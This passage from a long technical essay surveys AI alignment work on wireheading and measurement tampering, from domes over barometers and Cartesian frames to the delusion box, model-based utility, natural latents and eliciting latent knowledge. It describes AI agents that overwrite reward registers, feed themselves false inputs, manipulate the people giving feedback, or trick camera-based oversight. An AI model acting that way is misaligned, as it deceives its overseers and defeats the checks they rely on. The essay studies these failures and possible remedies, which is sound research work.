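The first term doesn't depend on the size of the domes, since even tiny ones raise every reading by 30. Each additional unit of coverage adds 30(1 − w) − 10, however much the AI has already covered. This number is negative if w is above two thirds, so the AI builds the smallest domes it can. If w is below two thirds, it covers the planet. At exactly two thirds, every size is equally good.

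But the result depends on how the cost of building grows with the area covered. If each additional square kilometre is harder to cover than the last, so that building costs 15c² instead of 10c, an AI with w at one half does best by covering half the surface. That requires domes of about 90 kilometres, in the middle of the unclear range, and the goal is hardly more complicated than before. A limited supply of building material would have a similar effect. The commenter's point also concerns the best finished plan, and an AI that intends to cover the planet may pass through every intermediate size on the way. So optimal behaviour can jump across the range where the word is vague, but designers can't rely on this.

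The domes show that the boundary is vague, but a vague boundary still leaves clear cases, just as noon is clearly day even though no exact minute separates day from night. Vagueness is also different from dependence on purpose. The inspector case has no borderline, since the trick clearly succeeds for one laboratory and clearly fails the other, whereas the domes have a borderline even after everyone has agreed on the goal. An engineer with a 90-kilometre dome can report that the reading is 15 hectopascals too high without deciding which side of the boundary the dome falls on.

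### Whether the word is worth keeping

Tom Everitt, commenting under Armstrong's post, said he had stopped using the term "wireheading". He starts from reward corruption, in which the reward the agent observes differs from its true performance, and divides it into gaming and tampering. He then divides tampering by whether the agent interferes with its reward function, its observations, or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. A reader can tell roughly what "reward function tampering" means without a definition. Everitt suggests that, in these terms, Armstrong's wireheading would be tampering with the measurement of a goal.

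The finer terms help locate an act on the chain from target to reward, but the classification still depends on purpose, because "true performance" already refers to what the designers want. When the laboratory only wants the inspector gone, the observed reward and the true performance match, and there is no corruption to classify. The dome also remains hard to classify, because an engineer has to decide whether pumping air around an instrument tampers with the observations or changes the thing observed.

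Everitt's terms are more useful for deciding whether tampering needs its own remedy. Another commenter, drafting a newsletter entry on the post, thought that wireheading as a whole was too fuzzy to have its own remedy. He would be surprised if a method solved all of wireheading but not other specification gaming, because he saw no feature of wireheading that such a method could exploit. But he accepted that narrower kinds, such as reward tampering, have clear features and can have their own solutions.

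The rock-and-diamond grid supports his view. An agent that judges future states by its present reward function has no reason to rewrite that function, but this design does not stop it from building domes. Engineers therefore have a reason to distinguish reward-function tampering from dome-building, since the remedy works only against the first. The distinction still depends on a purpose, but many engineers share that purpose and can check whether the remedy works.

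### Where the agent ends

In a comment on the post about the inspector, Everitt also asked whether the dependence on goals was like the "stance-dependency" of agents. He was alluding to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds roughly that a system counts as an agent when treating it as one helps us understand it. Armstrong answered that the two were analogous "to some extent". If what counts as the agent depends on a choice, so does what counts as its measurement channel, even when everyone agrees on the goal.

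Jiang used a video-game example to show that the same software can have different value functions, and identified which quantities depend on the agent's boundary and which do not. To see the difference, suppose the sky is equally likely to be clear or stormy, and a program can heat or cool the air. Heating earns a reward of 1 under a clear sky and 0 in a storm, while cooling earns the reverse. A camera photographs the sky, but a preprocessing step shrinks each photograph to a single grey dot that looks the same in both conditions.

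| Quantity | Preprocessing inside the agent | Preprocessing in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of heating | 1 if clear, 0 if stormy | 0.5 |
| Best achievable average reward | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average reward of always heating | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first column the agent receives the photograph, so the best policy in principle heats under clear skies and cools in storms. In the second it receives only the dot and can do no better than chance. The software is the same in both columns. The last row doesn't change because anyone can measure a fixed policy's average reward without saying where the agent begins.

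Jiang uses this to explain a known puzzle about the Bellman error, which measures the inconsistency between a program's estimates of value at successive moments. Sutton and Barto had shown that nobody can learn the Bellman error of a single estimate from ordinary data, even an infinite amount. Jiang considers this obvious, because the error depends on where one draws the boundary and the data do not.

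In a simulator, however, experimenters can estimate the error by returning to a state and trying again. To do this, they must decide what counts as the same state. They might copy the machine's entire memory, or only repeat the earlier observations and actions. Each choice corresponds to a different boundary and gives a definite answer. Experimenters can therefore measure a quantity that depends on the frame once their procedure fixes the frame.

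Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from the agent's edge to agency itself. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of the goal. They argue that each property depends on a prior choice:

- Boundary: a person holding a stick may or may not count the stick as part of himself. The example comes from the physicist Niels Bohr.
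- Source of action: a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over seems not to be the source of its own fall, but a causal test for this depends on which variables the modeller includes, as *Discovering Agents* acknowledges.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
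- Adaptation: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of the rule counts.

They call the four choices together a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to one.

The argument establishes that several choices are possible, but Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which would mean that there is no good reason to prefer any of them. Their examples don't show this. If someone opens a window in winter, a working thermostat turns up the heating and the broken one does not, which gives an observer a reason to attribute a goal to the first but not to the second. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a criterion. They describe their argument as purely philosophical,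 without a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof.

### Cartesian frames

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) had already defined one part of this mathematically, the line between agent and environment. It begins with a set W of possible worlds and no agent. A Cartesian frame adds a set A of ways the agent could choose to be, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. The split between agent and environment is then a way of dividing up the worlds, and many different splits can apply to the same W.

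Suppose that the weather AI can either do nothing or raise the pressure of the whole atmosphere, and that a separate logging program either copies the barometer or always writes "high". With the AI as the agent and the logger in the environment, the frame is a table:

| | Logger copies | Logger always writes "high" |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing | Low pressure, low log | Low pressure, high log |
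| AI raises pressure | High pressure, high log | High pressure, high log |

An engineer who regards the AI and the logger as one system would draw a different frame on the same worlds. The combined agent chooses both the row and the column, which leaves nothing for the environment to determine. Two of the agent's four choices lead to the same world. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) would count these two as one option, because it treats frames that differ only by duplicates as equivalent.

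In this theory an agent controls a fact if it has one choice that guarantees the fact and another that rules it out, whatever the environment does. In both frames the agent controls whether the pressure is high, but only the combined agent controls whether the log is true. The AI alone can guarantee a true log by raising the pressure, but it can't guarantee a false one, since the logger might be copying. So whether the agent can guarantee a false record depends on the frame, but each frame gives an exact answer.

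The theory also relates frames to one another. A map from the AI's frame to the combined frame consists of a function g, which sends each of the AI's choices to a choice of the combined agent, and a function h, which sends the combined agent's environment back to the AI's environment. The two functions must satisfy

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every choice a and every environment f, where the dot and the star stand for the outcome functions of the two frames. Here h can pick the copying logger, and g can add "and copy" to whatever the AI does. It follows from the equation that anything the AI can guarantee, the combined agent can guarantee too, because each outcome of g(a) is also an outcome of a. No map exists in the other direction. The frames differ, but in a definite and checkable way.

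Garrabrant's theorem about measurement in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* shows that an agent can't both observe and control the same fact in one frame. In this theory, an agent observes a fact if it can make any of its choices conditional on that fact. If it could also control the fact, it could adopt the policy "make the pressure low if it is high, and high if it is low", which contradicts itself. Rohin Shah restates this in his Alignment Newsletter summary as a requirement that all control over an observable fact lie in the environment.

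The content of the log is therefore not an input for the combined agent. This conflicts with the textbook picture, in which a learner receives its readings. It also seems to conflict with ordinary life, since people check things they have just done. Shah's account of time resolves the second conflict. A chess player chooses her first move and can later take it into account, but in the theory the later player has a new frame, in which the first move belongs to the environment. In the same way, an AI could write a false entry on Monday and read it as data on Tuesday.

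The choice of which set of possible worlds to use matters as much as the choice of where to draw the boundary within it. Suppose an engineer describes each world only by what the log contains. "Low pressure, high log" and "high pressure, high log" then become the same world, and nobody using this description can distinguish tampering from success. Garrabrant and colleagues define this kind of coarsening precisely, but the person using the theory chooses how much detail to keep.

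Cartesian frames describe an agent's options but not which outcomes anyone wants, so they can't replace the designers' purpose. Shah also cautions readers not to expect the theory to explain how to look at a neural network and find agents inside it.

### When the agent includes itself in its model

So far, an observer has chosen the frame, and moving it has not changed the software. A designer can also build a frame into the agent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that embedded agents must reason about themselves as physical systems like any other, which AIXI does not do.

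Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct alternative, which they call joint AIXI. It treats its own actions and the percepts it receives as a single sequence, and predicts both with one very general mixture of hypotheses. They test it on almost the simplest possible environment, in which each percept is a copy of the agent's last action:

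$$e_t = a_t$$

Suppose each percept matches the agent's action, much as it would for an AI that writes a number into its reward register and then reads it back. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct percepts up to time t shrinks to zero as t grows. The model never reliably assigns high probability to the next percept matching the action. Under AIXI's usual model, the corresponding probability always stays above some fixed positive number. Drawing the boundary in a different place can therefore prevent an ideal learner from learning a pattern that any person would notice.

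The failure arises only with a sequence of actions that no computer program could generate and that an adversary has in effect picked to mislead the learner. Joint AIXI's own policy may never produce such a sequence, and it is unknown whether Joint AIXI behaves well when it follows that policy. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a small repair restores learning in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, even with adversarial actions. The repair rescales the original mixture's probabilities, which can add up to less than one, so that they add up to exactly one at each step.

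They also point to an earlier variant, reflective AIXI, which uses an idealized oracle to avoid the problem. This agent can trivially switch between the two ways of modelling its actions, though it still requires unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on that work. Its agents predict a whole "universe" that includes their own behaviour, and their predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among the hypotheses they consider.

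These results show that putting an agent inside its own model has drawbacks that depend on the design, and later designs have reduced them. They don't imply that an embedded agent has no boundary. They also concern prediction, and an agent that predicted its register perfectly still couldn't tell from the predictions alone that anyone meant the register to stand for air pressure.

### Relative and exact

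Something can be relative and still be well defined. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are exact, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Some facts are the same in both frames. If a second passenger walks forward at 2 metres per second on the same train, he is 1 metre per second faster than the first in either frame.

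The comparison has limits. Physics has a conversion rule for any pair of velocities, but nobody has a rule for converting one team's verdict on tampering into another's. The maps between Cartesian frames don't provide one, because they compare only what agents can do. Descriptions also aren't all equally good, as they are for steady motion, since some leave out a variable that the agent can set. The comparison shows only that a relative boundary can be exact, so a critic who calls this boundary meaningless needs a reason other than its being relative.

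A better test is to ask which verdicts stay the same when the frame changes. This test can use the same three models of the dome, with two more acts added. One is tampering with a barometer so that it reads 1,030 while the air stays at 1,000 everywhere. The other is raising the pressure to 1,030 across the whole atmosphere, including the air at the stations.

| Act | Barometer should match the atmosphere; atmosphere is the target | Barometer should match local air; atmosphere is the target | Barometer should match local air; local air is the target |
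|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored barometer | Tampering | Tampering | Tampering |
| Small dome | Tampering | Gaming | Task done |
| Pressure raised everywhere | Task done | Task done | Task done |

The models differ only on the dome. The doctored barometer counts as tampering in all of them, because its reading matches nothing that any of the teams wants to measure. A team that wanted the reading itself would not call it tampering, and Armstrong allows for this: if two AIs compete for the highest score in a game and nobody cares how they get it, an AI that seizes the score has done its job. But when the target is something other than the reading, the clear cases don't depend on finer choices of purpose or frame.

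Models can agree and all be wrong. If an AI raised the pressure with carbon dioxide, the task would count as done under all three teams' models, because they all left breathable air out of their targets.

The word "tampering" combines two questions that the Cartesian example separates, whether the measurement has failed and whether the agent caused the failure. The world with low pressure and a high log contains a false record in both frames, but who falsified it changes with the frame. If the logger is part of the environment, the AI did nothing and received a wrong reading, whereas if the logger is part of the agent, the agent wrote the false entry itself. The first question is therefore more stable, while the answer to the second depends on where somebody draws the agent's boundary.

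Abel and colleagues suggest choosing a frame by its predictive power. Here that criterion gives the same result as the earlier rule that a model should represent whatever the agent can set. Both rule out the model that leaves out the air at the barometer, but neither gives a reason to prefer one of the other two.

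## The view that the boundary lies in concepts of the world

On this view, an agent respects the boundary when its goal is about its concepts of the world, and has a reason to tamper with the measurement when its goal is about its inputs. An agent that plans uses a model to predict what its actions will lead to. If its goal refers to the atmosphere in that model and not to a barometer's reading, it has no reason to tamper with the barometer, because it predicts that doing so would leave the atmosphere unchanged.

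### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), used a thought experiment to work out which agents would falsify their own inputs. They put a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a small program d, which the box applies to the incoming observation:

$$o_t = d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

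Here o^e is what the world sends and o is what the agent receives. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

Consider an agent that maximizes reward, where reward is part of the observation and can't exceed 1. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p, because the box can supply a reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The agent therefore turns to the box no later than when

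$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.8 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is 83% sure the box exists. If honest work earns 0.5, being 67% sure is enough.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One has the goal of observing a certain pattern, so it programs the box to display that pattern. The other has the goal of predicting its inputs correctly, so it feeds itself an easily predicted sequence. Both lose their real observations of the world, whereas the reward-maximizer can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since it learns little from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to be nearly certain about the box.

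A knowledge-seeking agent is of little use to someone who wants it to build a bridge. Later designs tried to let designers choose the goal without giving the agent an incentive to use the delusion box.

### Three agents and a video of a bridge

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski imagines designers who teach a system to build bridges by showing it examples. They train a classifier to recognize a finished bridge and use its output to drive the system. The system could then play a video of a bridge in front of its own camera.

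Suppose the classifier gives 1 to an image of a bridge and 0 to anything else, and a register stores the result. The system has three plans. It can try to build the bridge, with a 0.9 chance of success. It can show the camera the video, or overwrite the register with a 1.

A standard reinforcement learner predicts the number that will end up in the register, so it assigns a value of 0.9 to building and 1 to either trick.

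Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed an observation-utility agent instead. For each plan, it predicts the possible histories of its actions and observations. It then scores each history with the utility function it has now, and weights the scores by their probabilities:

$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_h P(h \mid \text{plan})\; U_{\text{now}}(h)$$

This agent gains nothing by overwriting the register, like the agent in the rock-and-diamond grid that kept to its current reward parameters. But if U depends only on the camera images in h, the video still scores 1.

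Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, added a step between the observations and the score. The agent first learns a model q of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then matches the designers' specification, such as "a bridge across the river", to some structure in that model. Finally, it computes utility from the hidden states z that the model considers likely, given the history:

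$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

For the video plan, the model predicts a screen in front of the camera and no bridge over the river, so the plan scores 0.

| Plan | Reinforcement learner | Observation-utility agent that scores images | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the bridge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Show the camera a video | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overwrite the register | 1 | 0 | 0 |

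The last two columns are more similar than they look. Hibbard's u(h) is also a function of the history, and Dewey showed that any agent can be described as an observation-utility agent. A function that took account of the agent's actions could give the video a 0, because the history would include the agent fetching the screen. In practice, the two columns differ in whether the function relies on an inference about what produced the images. Hibbard insists that this inference must use the record of actions, since otherwise the agent can't allow for having blocked its own view.

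Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. He can't see or hear his dogs, but he cares whether they are happy and believes they are resting in the kitchen. He is evaluating his mental model, which he formed from observations, and he would avoid a delusion that stopped him from keeping it accurate.

He then proved, for a small example, that an agent of this kind would refuse the box. The environment has three on-off variables that run through a fixed cycle, except that one of them has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and earns utility by correctly guessing the third. It could replace its observations with any values it chose, but it leaves them alone because it would otherwise miss the flips and guess less accurately. After 50 steps without looking, there is about a 40% chance that at least one flip has happened.

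This reason for refusing depends on the flips. As Hibbard points out, in a fully predictable world an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe the world, so falsifying its observations would neither help nor harm it. His results are also examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents.

A goal defined over a model can still give an agent a reason to tamper with its measurements if the goal refers to the wrong part of the model, since an accurate model also contains the camera and the register. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two cases. If utility depends only on the inner state of the world, regardless of what the agent does to its own senses, the agent has no incentive to delude itself. If utility depends on the reward signal after any self-delusion, the agent gets the most utility by fixing that signal at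 its maximum. Both goals are about states of the world, so defining a goal over a model instead of inputs is not enough to prevent tampering.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Observation-utility agents solve what Demski calls the "easy problem of wireheading". The "hard problem" arises when the designers can't write down the utility function and put it inside the agent. For example, they may want the agent to satisfy a person whose wishes it has to learn. The easiest way to do this might be to change the person, or what the person says.

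Dewey's value learners have a probability distribution over utility functions, and they update it as evidence comes in. Suppose that a town is equally likely to want a road bridge or a footbridge. Building at once is worth 0.5 to the agent, while asking first might subtract 0.1 and leave 0.9. To see the benefit of asking, the agent has to evaluate the plan by what it will know afterwards. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why this need not bring back the incentive for the agent to change its own goals. The updates follow an abstract rule about which histories count as evidence, so a physical change to the agent's memory doesn't count unless the rule allows it.

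The rule may have gaps. If it accepts the mayor's word as evidence of what the town wants, the agent may do better by persuading the mayor to ask for a footbridge, which is cheaper to build. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes direct wireheading from this shifting of evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes to remove the incentive by having the agent evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. The agent would then judge the footbridge as the town would have before the persuasion. This protects against persuasion but also ignores people who change their minds for good reasons, unless the designers update the reference date.

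Tom Everitt matches the easy problem to tampering with a reward function and the hard problem to tampering with feedback. The delusion box, which he classes as input tampering, fits neither. Demski answered a similar question by distinguishing an easy and a hard version of the delusion box problem. In the easy version, the agent's model includes the box, so a model-based agent predicts that the box will not produce a bridge. In the hard version, the agent's model of the world is imperfect, so it may enter a "generalized delusion box" that the model doesn't represent as one. Embedded agents such as Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy are always exposed to the hard version, because they are smaller than the world they model.

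A goal defined in terms of a model therefore protects the agent only as far as the model is right. Hibbard accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), but he thinks an agent with a bad model faces simpler dangers. His example is that he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook the pistol on his table for a hair dryer. The comparison is fair for random errors, but an optimizer searches for plans that score well in its model, so it is likely to find some that do so only because the model is wrong. For example, an agent whose model can't tell a painted plywood bridge from a steel one will probably choose plywood because it is cheaper.

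The agent also has to learn what the word "bridge" refers to. Demski points out that "whatever people labelled as a bridge in this system's training examples" fits the examples at least as well as "bridge" does. He suggests that people could judge made-up cases, including bridges in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. But the agent would first have to explain its concepts in terms that people understand.

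### Values and latent variables

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth traces these difficulties to a common source, which is that people mostly value things they don't observe. They value trees, other people and the happiness of strangers. These are latent variables, meaning quantities in a person's model of the world that the person infers from observations. People also want these things to be real. Someone who hopes that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily wants this to be true, not just to believe it, and may never find out whether it is.

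This makes it unclear what an AI should optimize. The person's estimate of the latent variable is a bad target. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person marks down worlds in which mass graves appear in the news, so the AI learns to keep massacres out of the news. The AI could instead optimize the variable's true value, but that may not exist outside the person's model. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model won't include ghosts.

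The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in somebody's model, and what "correspond" means. Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid the problem, because they would still judge each action with their own models. A premodern villager, for example, has no useful opinion about genetic engineering because the idea doesn't fit into the villager's model.

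Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree helps predict others. That predictive power doesn't depend on the human concept. So at least some latent variables seem to match something other minds could find.

### When the valued object disappears

The same gap can appear within a single agent when it learns better physics. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis (an ontology is the set of things that a model contains). His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case its goal refers to nothing.

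de Blanc's solution is to translate the new model into the old one. If U gives the utility of each state in the old ontology, and φ converts each new state into a probability distribution over old states, then the agent can evaluate a new state by converting it first:

$$U_{\text{new}} = U \circ \phi$$

His method chooses φ together with a map in the other direction. It adjusts both maps until each model can simulate the other as well as possible and the two models predict similar observations.

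De Blanc tried this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers a fifth position. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. He calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and is too slow for large ones.

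The method also always produces some translation, even when the valued object, such as a ghost, has no counterpart, because φ gives a probability distribution over old states for every new state. Wentworth would prefer a method that reports an error in such cases. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposes arranging the translation in advance. The designers fix a loose model in which the goal makes sense, and the agent considers only hypotheses that come with an interpretation in that model. The agent can then learn a great deal without a crisis, but it can never conclude that the loose model was wrong.

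In her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy looks for an ontology general enough that the agent would not need to replace it. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent represents its uncertainty with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. Its hypotheses describe both the physical world and the outputs of computations, and a formal rule determines which computations a given physical world is running. The agent's goal concerns these facts and not its own observations, so a video in front of its camera has no value in itself. Goals about objects such as bridges are harder to specify, because one would have to say which computation a bridge is. The theory also stops the agent from ever preferring that fewer computations run, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent suffering. Kosoy considers it unclear whether the theory can reasonably describe human values.

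### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the most developed answer to the pointers problem. They ask when an agent can be sure that one of its concepts has a counterpart in another agent's model, given that it can't inspect the other agent's concepts. Both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those parts with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions.

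- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

In symbols, with H standing for the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε for a small allowance,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon, \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

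Suppose that the air over a small town has a uniform pressure of either 1,000 or 1,030 hectopascals. Ten barometers measure it, each with its own random error of about 1 hectopascal. Call five of them X₁ and the other five X₂. Given the pressure, the two groups' readings are independent, so mediation holds. Either group is enough to tell whether the pressure is high or low, so redundancy holds too. Pressure is therefore a natural latent over the two groups. It remains one if any one barometer is lost, since four barometers identify the pressure almost as well as five. Even if the AI tampers with one, most of the barometers in each group still correctly indicate whether the pressure is high or low. The error of a particular barometer is not a natural latent, because it can't be inferred from the other group's readings.

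Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the first agent's latent variable is natural and the second agent's latent variables satisfy mediation, the second agent's variables determine the first agent's. This is because anything that can be learned from each group of barometers alone must be contained in whatever fully explains the connection between the groups. Conversely, a concept that is certain to be translatable must satisfy the redundancy condition, meaning that it can be recovered from either group alone, because the second agent could have used the readings in X₁ or those in X₂ as its explanation.

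The result tolerates small errors. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the experiment. The second batch leaves an average of roughly 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

This is the best evidence so far that part of the boundary could be independent of the describer. The ghosts' happiness fails the test, since no two parts of the world each reveal it. De Blanc's temperature passes, at least in a simple case. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container, which any moderately large portion of the gas reveals. An agent that lost the concept of an atom could still have a variable that determined the temperature.

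However, the theorem assumes that the agents have already agreed on X₁ and X₂, and this choice matters in the case of the domes. Suppose that the pressure over the town is equally likely to be high or low, and that the AI puts domes over all ten barometers half the time, regardless of the pressure. Both groups now read high whenever the pressure is high or the domes are in place. After a high reading, the pressure outside has a one-in-three chance of being low, so the readings no longer determine it. They still determine the pressure of the air at the instruments, which also explains why the two groups agree. The natural latent over the readings is now this local pressure.

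If X₂ is a set of measurements that the domes don't affect, such as readings from aircraft, the pressure outside no longer depends on the ten barometers alone, but somebody still has to decide to include the aircraft. Natural latents reduce choosing a concept to choosing which parts of the world to compare, but that is similar to the earlier choice of variables.

There may also be no natural latent. In the earlier versions of the example, the target was the average pressure of the whole planet, which no single station determines because each has its own weather. Designers can still define such a quantity, but the theorem does not guarantee that another agent's model will contain it.

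*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes an older criticism from the statistician Brian Everitt, who complained in 1984 that researchers name the latent variables in their models and then treat them as real. He argued that describing verbal ability as what certain tests have in common is only shorthand for the correlations between the tests. This criticism partly applies to natural latents, since the redundancy condition makes each one a function of the observations. But it has less force against them than against latent variables in general, because any two natural latents over the same observations contain the same information, whereas two researchers can fit the same test scores with quite different factors.

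Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that minds converge on similar concepts in practice. Children learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers find concepts inside neural networks that people can interpret. This evidence makes convergence plausible for common concepts, but it is weaker for the concepts an optimizer would form under unusual conditions, such as a town full of domes.

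### An agent that comes to value diamonds

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks that much of this work starts from a mistake about reinforcement learning. He argues that reward is a signal that changes the learner by strengthening whatever processing led to the rewarded action, and that the learner does not necessarily pursue it. If training rewards an agent for collecting diamonds before the agent knows anything about its training, the agent may come to value diamonds rather than reward. If it later discovers the reward register, it will have no reason to overwrite it, because doing so produces no diamonds. The agent might even stop its own learning to keep its present values.

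On this account, an agent could end up with a goal about the world without anyone writing a model-based utility function. The table of plans would also be wrong about many reinforcement learners, since it is based on the assumption that they choose whatever they predict will raise the register. Demski agrees that the definition of a reinforcement learner doesn't require it to choose this way, but he doubts that feedback can rule out an agent that does.

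Turner's argument shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training will usually produce one. The example requires the preference for diamonds to form before the agent understands reward, so it doesn't cover a system that has read about AI training before it receives any reward. The agent may also come to value something close to diamonds, such as objects that glitter. It would then fill the room with cut glass instead of diamonds. This would be gaming, but the agent would not have tampered with the register.

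### Whose concepts

The weather AI could have the same problem with a perfect model. If "air pressure" in its goal means the pressure of the air at the stations, it will leave the barometers alone and build domes over the stations to control the pressure inside. It has then respected the boundary as its own concepts define it. The view explains why an agent might refuse to deceive itself, but a goal defined over concepts protects the designers only if the agent's concepts match theirs.

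Two commenters on Wentworth's post disagreed about how hard this is to arrange. One expected an advanced AI to find the right concepts by understanding English. The other replied that people and machines could use the same words for different things. For example, an AI's concept of a fusion power generator might contain only the most efficient physics, while an engineer's would include the safety rules. Wentworth argued that understanding isn't enough. An AI rewarded when someone presses a button may know exactly what that person wants from a generator and still supply a design whose faults the person will notice only after pressing the button.

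Demski argues that an AI should learn a person's standards of belief as well as the person's values. If an AI shared all of a person's values but was convinced, unlike the person, that the moon is made of blue cheese, it could still make plans that the person had good reason to distrust. Because human beliefs are often poor, Demski means the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, rather than those they happen to have. These include their views on what to do when something they value turns out not to exist. For example, someone who stops believing in ghosts may decide that the memory of the dead was what mattered, and no mapping between two models of physics would have produced that conclusion.

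Designers who settle on the right concept still need to check that the agent's goal refers to it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine the two usual ways of looking for goals, watching what a system does and probing its internal states. They find technical and conceptual problems with both, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. As with the two thermostats, some attributions of goals still predict behaviour better than others. But an agent that values the atmosphere and one that values the readings may behave identically as long as honest work is the easiest way to improve both.

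## The view that an unusual mechanism is the mark of tampering

Engineers can study what caused a particular barometer reading, even when an agent's behaviour does not reveal whether it values the atmosphere or the readings. If cold, dense air over the country has usually caused high readings, a high reading with another cause is suspicious. Engineers can recognise this without having defined where the atmosphere ends and the instrument begins.

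### A diamond and a camera

The proposal grew out of a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI operates the security devices of a building with a diamond inside. A predictor within the AI forecasts what a camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the forecast would look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

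A predictor that correctly forecasts the false picture seems to contain the information that the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues considered extracting this information by training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only in simple cases, and two different kinds of reporter would give all of those answers. One is a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's internal account of the room into human terms, and the other is a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two disagree only where the video would mislead a person, and nobody can supply the right answers in those cases.

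### The usual reason

A later proposal does without the reporter. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano describes a procedure with three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears safe on camera and really is safe.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, of why it forecasts a safe-looking diamond in those cases.
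3. When a new plan leads to the same forecast, check whether the explanation still applies, and flag the plan if it does not.

Suppose a camera keeps showing a diamond, and the explanation is that light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. If a thief swaps in a replica between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer applies, even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom. Diamonds normally last because small disturbances don't rearrange their atoms, whereas here a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. Christiano is willing to define theft by this test, so an action that leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason does not count as stealing it.

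The replica case already makes the owner's purpose relevant again. Someone who inherited the diamond from a grandmother would agree that it had been stolen, but someone who only wanted a stone to cut glass would have lost nothing.

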